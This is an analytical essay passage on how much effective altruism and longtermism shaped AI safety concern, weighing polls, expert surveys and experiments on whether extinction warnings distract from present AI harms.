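Scott Alexander, the blogger whose essay on OpenAI reached Musk in 2016, made one of the boldest claims for the movement's influence in "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism" (2023). He credited effective altruists with founding the field of AI safety and developing it until scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. He also thought they had won over the public, citing a poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

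Agreement in a poll may not mean much, and if the movement did win over the public, it won agreement more than enthusiasm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the statement that had won over 70 per cent of voters.

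Alexander's list of achievements also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This made chatbots better behaved and far more useful, which helped make ChatGPT possible. Someone who thinks ChatGPT started a dangerous race could consider developing this method one of the movement's worst mistakes.

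Grantmakers have been more cautious. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy said only that there might have been effects on government funding, and it admitted that some of the research would have happened anyway. MacAskill is more confident about what the movement can still do. In a 2025 forum essay, "Effective altruism in the age of AGI", he urged effective altruists to help society prepare for AGI in many ways besides making AI safe.

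Other people in the movement's circle doubt that it achieved much. A commenter on the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* found no clear evidence that AI safety advocates had improved the course of AI. The commenter argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made dangerous machines familiar, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without the advocates. This is plausible for the general idea that AI is dangerous, but the films don't account for the research that the movement's donors paid for or the reporting rule they probably helped draft.

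### Scientists with no tie to longtermism

Many AI scientists fear a catastrophe without belonging to any of these movements. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should eventually expect machines to take control. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent thought there was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Ord used the survey in *The Precipice* to show that some AI researchers were concerned too. But people close to the movement ran the survey, and only about a fifth of the researchers they invited replied, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part.

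Hinton had heard the argument long before he accepted it. According to a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Eight years later he left Google to warn about AI, after the abilities of new language models had changed his mind. Bostrom's arguments may have helped him interpret what he saw, but they hadn't been enough to persuade him.

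*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, central to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that power helps with almost any goal. Most of the concerned experts therefore can't have got their concern from reading the book closely. But the least concerned experts also knew the least about such ideas, perhaps because reading about them makes people more worried or because worried people read more.

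The survey also gave each expert one of four texts at random: a passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Random assignment can separate the effect of reading a text from the traits of people who choose to read it, though it doesn't reproduce the effect of reading a whole book or having friends recommend one.

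### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

David Thorstad agrees with longtermists on some points and has edited a book on longtermism with them. But in a 2024 blog post, he argued that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they do now, and that politicians can use it to hide their failure to deal with that harm. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* made a similar complaint and also argued that such talk encourages an arms race and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate.

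Some critics attribute the focus on extinction to its proponents' wealth. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) quotes one criticism that rich people are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Biased hiring software and mistaken arrests after face-recognition matches are more likely to hurt people who are not rich.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two steps. The first is that such talk increases investment and hype, lets executives dominate policy debates, and makes companies and politicians concentrate on the future. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today. The paper found no evidence that such talk had increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from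 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in this conclusion, although readers can check the reasoning.

The ChatGPT explanation fits the boom after 2022 better than the earlier history. Fear of superintelligence contributed to Musk's support for OpenAI, and perhaps to the first investments in Anthropic. It therefore probably brought some money into AI, but it is unlikely to explain most of the tens of billions that followed.

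Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second they rated how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

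Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

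In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present problems. The experiments support this for ordinary people who have just read a few headlines. They can't show what happens after years of news coverage, and they didn't test effects on funding or legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, also notes that the result leaves these institutional effects open.

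The difference matters because foundation money and hearing time are limited, while a person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. If a Senate committee has time for ten hearings on AI and gives six to catastrophic risks, it has four left for everything else. But those six might otherwise have covered computer chips rather than discrimination. To show that bias research lost money, critics would need to find donors who had funded it, or were about to, and then switched to funding work on extinction risks. Tallinn isn't an example, because he came to AI through fear of catastrophe and probably would never have paid for studies of hiring software.

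The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that attention to one danger may also help with others. For instance, a rule that requires companies to report serious incidents could help people who worry about either kind of harm. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His argument is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show how much of a legislature's time the subject deserves.

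### Where the accounts make different predictions

| Question | Prediction | Rival prediction | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do founders do when an idea becomes expensive? | If it drives them, they accept the cost | If it only justifies their plans, they reinterpret or drop it | Yes, from company decisions, which so far point both ways |
| What do founders write in private? | If they are sincere, they express the same fears as in public | If the fears are only for show, they write mainly about money and control | Partly. OpenAI's emails contain plenty of both |
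| What happens when a large donor disappears? | If money holds the community together, people leave | If belief does, many stay for less pay | Yes, by following the people whose grants ended |
| Why do scientists start to worry? | If the community persuaded them, worry follows contact with its books, courses or grants | If AI itself persuaded them, worry rises everywhere after a big advance | Yes, with repeated surveys that also ask what people have read |
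| Does talk of extinction use up money and time? | Grants and hearings on present harms fall as those on extinction rise | Both rise together | Yes, from grant databases and legislative records |
| Would companies be building AGI without these ideas? | No, or much later | Yes, at about the same time | No |

FTX's collapse offers a partial test of whether money or belief keeps people in the community. The field kept growing after the Future Fund stopped paying grants in November 2022. Belief may explain this, but other donors also replaced the money, and ChatGPT came out the same month. Researchers could learn more by comparing people who lost a promised Future Fund grant with similar people who had already received theirs, to see how many in each group still worked on AI safety a few years later.
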